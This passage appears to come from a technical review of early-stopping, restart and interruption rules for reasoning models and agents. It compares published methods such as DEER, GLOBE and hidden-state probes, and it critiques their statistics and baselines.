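The last row suggests that a signal about the individual trace could be much more useful than one about the question. But an ideal rule also uses no compute on traces that never reach a right answer, so part of the saving comes from knowing in advance which attempts will fail.

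Chance also inflates these figures. If the true success rate were 50% at every point of a trace, each estimate from 16 answers would have a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, and the highest of 20 estimates would typically be more than 20 points too high. This may explain much of the 17-point average drop on GPQA from the best point of a trace to its end. On MATH-500, where most answers are right and chance matters less, the drop is 1.8 points, close to what Zhou and colleagues found. Guan and colleagues report that 64% of reasoning tokens came after the point of highest accuracy. With four answers per cut instead of 16, the figure would have been 75%, so with more than 16 it would probably fall below 64%.

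They tested one published method for each kind of choice, and all three did worse than the corresponding ideal rule.

### Hidden states against confidence and a fixed limit

The November 2026 audit in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* compared ten practical stopping rules on the same traces from five models on eight benchmarks. Two of the rules, Thought Calibration and TERMINATOR, use hidden states. DEER stops when the model is confident in a trial answer, and EntroCut stops when the entropy is low. Statistical Early Exit tracks how uncertainty builds up over the trace. The table averages accuracy over the five models.

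| Rule | Mathematics and science | Coding | Factual questions | Efficiency, mathematics and science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 76% | 45% | 58% | – |
| No reasoning | 39% | 29% | 53% | – |
| Statistical Early Exit | 76% | 45% | 58% | 0.21 |
| DEER | 70% | 42% | 55% | 0.30 |
| EntroCut | 70% | 37% | 55% | 0.31 |
| Thought Calibration | 51% | 37% | 52% | 0.14 |
| TERMINATOR | 45% | 36% | 46% | 0.07 |

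Efficiency compares each rule's token use with that of an ideal rule at many levels of accuracy. It is 1 for a rule that uses as few tokens as the ideal one at every level, and a level that a rule never reaches counts as zero. Statistical Early Exit kept the accuracy of full reasoning because it rarely saved many tokens. On mathematics and science, DEER and EntroCut lowered accuracy by about 6 percentage points, and the two hidden-state rules lowered it by 25 and 31.

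The hidden-state rules mostly failed by stopping too early. They were trained on mathematics problems with known answers, so the change of task could explain their poor results on factual questions, but they also lost the most accuracy on mathematics and science. The audit tested each rule at only one setting, and a more cautious threshold might have worked better. Thought Calibration's setting corresponded to a 5% risk, which again shows that such a guarantee may be of little use on new models and questions.

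A model forced to stop reasoning sometimes continues in its answer. After some early stops, nearly half of the answers from Qwen3.5-4B, the successor to Qwen3-4B, contained signs that the model was still working on the problem. Even when an early answer was right, a judge model almost always rated the shortened reasoning as weaker support for it.

A fixed token limit is a harder baseline to beat than full reasoning. Across 15 combinations of model and task, Dong and colleagues found that a limit chosen on labeled questions saved 20.5% of the tokens while losing at most 5% of the questions. A small classifier that used trial answers and their probabilities saved 22.7%. Results varied widely between tasks. With Qwen3-32B, the classifier saved 17.0 percentage points more than the limit on GSM8K but 14.3 points less on the multiple-choice MMLU-Pro. On MATH-500, a hidden-state probe saved 14.1%,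 hardly more than the fixed limit (13.7%) and much less than the classifier (25.2%).

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports a better result for hidden states. A probe trained on MATH-500 kept 98% of the model's full accuracy on that benchmark while saving 26% of the tokens, and it beat cutting every trace at a fixed percentage of its length. That baseline differs from a fixed token limit because it requires knowing a trace's full length, which is unknown until the trace ends. On logic puzzles, the probe saved only 6% of the tokens, and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%.

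### GLOBE's test for circling

Peng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *GLOBE*, use a geometric rule that resembles the hidden-state scores, but they apply it to the text. A separate encoder turns each segment of a trace, usually a sentence or two, into a vector u(j) of length 1. The path reverses direction if

(u(j + 1) − u(j)) · (u(j + 2) − u(j + 1)) < 0

GLOBE also computes Q, the directness of the path after J segments (start-to-end distance divided by path length).

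Until a trace has four reversals, GLOBE asks the model for trial answers and stops if the model gives a confident one. After that, it stops once the trace has at least eight reversals and Q is at most 0.14.

GLOBE cut output by 49.7% across two models and five benchmarks, and its accuracy averaged 80.6%, compared with 80.0% for full reasoning. DEER averaged 78.1% and needed more tokens with both models. However, turning reasoning off lowered accuracy by at most 3.6 percentage points on four of the five benchmarks, so stopping early risked little accuracy on those four. Peng and colleagues also chose the thresholds using one of the test sets, though excluding that set barely changes the savings.

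The formula may not specifically detect circling. Suppose all segments are equally far from one another, as might happen if each covered a different point. Every turn then counts as a reversal, and Q equals 1/(J − 1). At the tenth segment, with eight reversals, Q is 0.11, so GLOBE would stop even though the text had repeated nothing. In that case, the rule is equivalent to a fixed limit of ten segments. Peng and colleagues did not compare GLOBE with a fixed limit, a test that would show how much the geometry adds.

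Their analysis of GSM8K also shows how base rates affect the result of an intervention. With a Qwen model, stopping early corrected 29.8% of the answers that were wrong after full reasoning and made 0.94% of the right ones wrong. Because about 97% of the answers were right after full reasoning, each effect changes accuracy by about one percentage point, and the two nearly cancel.

### When to restart

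If a trace has stalled without a usable answer, stopping saves tokens but does not solve the problem, while a fresh attempt might. Bulut measured how often fresh attempts succeed as the token budget grows, making four attempts at each problem with each budget and counting the problem as solved if at least three were right. Bulut excluded problems that a model could solve almost immediately, which left about 40 for each of two small models.

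Ministral-3 3B solved 0% of the problems with a budget of 1,024 tokens, 19% with 2,048, 45% with 4,096 and 79% with 8,192. Gemma-4 E4B stayed between 10% and 12%. Bulut calls the first model compute-starved and the second capability-limited, at least within this range of budgets.

The same stall therefore calls for different responses. Ministral mostly needs more tokens. Restarting it with 1,000 tokens left would replace the current trace with an attempt that has almost no chance, so it should either continue or get a much larger budget. Gemma gains nothing from a larger budget, so it makes more sense to stop and give the problem to a stronger model. In general, if B tokens remain, a restart is worthwhile when

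R(B) > V(t)

where R(B) is the success rate of fresh attempts with B tokens, and V(t) assumes the same number. A stall detector says something about V at most. Measuring R takes labeled problems, although one set of measurements can serve for many traces of the same kind.

Bulut also compared continuing a trace with restarting it, using the same total number of tokens and counting those already written. Continuing did better in all nine exact comparisons, by a median of 31 percentage points. But Bulut selected these traces because continuations from their last measured point usually succeeded. The result shows that good partial reasoning is worth keeping, but it doesn't apply to stalled traces.

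Abandoning a good trace usually wastes tokens, but the model can still solve the problem. Of 178 problem-model pairs, Bulut classed only one as having partial reasoning that a restart could not replace within the budgets tested. Restarting a trace stuck in a loop also removes the confused text, which Pipis and colleagues found could get even a stronger model stuck.

Subhnil and colleagues argue that the right response also depends on whether the model could never have solved the problem, went wrong partway, or still had a chance at the end. A restart helps most when the model went wrong partway. Going back to just before the error would save more tokens than restarting, but their probe could not reliably locate the error.

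### Interrupting an agent that loops or drifts

Sending the model a message is a milder response than restarting it. *The Cognitive Companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026) tested this with Gemma 4 E4B as an agent, a model that works through a task in several steps. It compared two ways to decide when to interrupt the agent. In the first, the same model reviewed the three latest steps, judged whether the agent was looping, drifting off topic, stuck or on track, and wrote guidance if needed. In the second, a linear probe on layer 28 estimated the chance that the reasoning had degraded. The reviews added about 11% to the running time, and the probe added no measurable time.

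Khan and Khan ran each of six tasks three times without a monitor and three times with each kind of monitor. Gemma itself graded the results. The table gives the change in quality in standard deviations, where positive numbers mean improvement.

| Task | Expected difficulty | Monitoring model | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar paradox | Looping | +0.71 | +2.04 |
| Ship of Theseus | Looping | −0.82 | −0.82 |
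| Consciousness | Drifting | +0.43 | +0.87 |
| Startup design | Drifting | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Database choice | Little, clear goal | −0.82 | 0.00 |
| Algorithm design | Little, clear goal | +0.77 | +0.73 |

The average change was +0.05 with the monitoring model and +0.47 with the probe. Khan and Khan conclude that interruptions help on tasks prone to looping or drifting and are neutral or harmful on structured ones. The table doesn't support such a clear division, because both monitors did harm on one of the two looping tasks and helped on one of the two structured tasks. The paper's averages for each type of task also disagree with its results for the individual tasks. For example, it reports an average of 0.00 for the probe on structured tasks, but the two values in the table average +0.37.

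With three runs per condition, each effect has a standard error of about 0.8, so most could be due to chance. An effect of −0.82 would result if five of the six runs scored the same and one monitored run scored lower. The study also found no improvement in quality on two smaller models.

The probe was trained on very few examples. Its best AUROC, 0.84, comes from 35 steps, 10 of them labeled degraded. The session with all six tasks produced only three degraded examples out of 32, too few to calculate an AUROC by cross-validation. The labels came from the monitoring model, so the probe was trained to reproduce that model's judgments rather than to recognize degraded reasoning independently.

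Khan and Khan set the probe's threshold for interrupting at 0.55, but they trained the probe as though half of the examples were degraded, so a score of 0.55 doesn't necessarily mean a 55% chance of degraded reasoning. If the probe is otherwise well calibrated, the chance at the threshold is 33% when 10 of 35 steps are degraded, and 11% when 3 of 32 are. Sending the same messages at random steps would show whether the timing of the interruptions matters.
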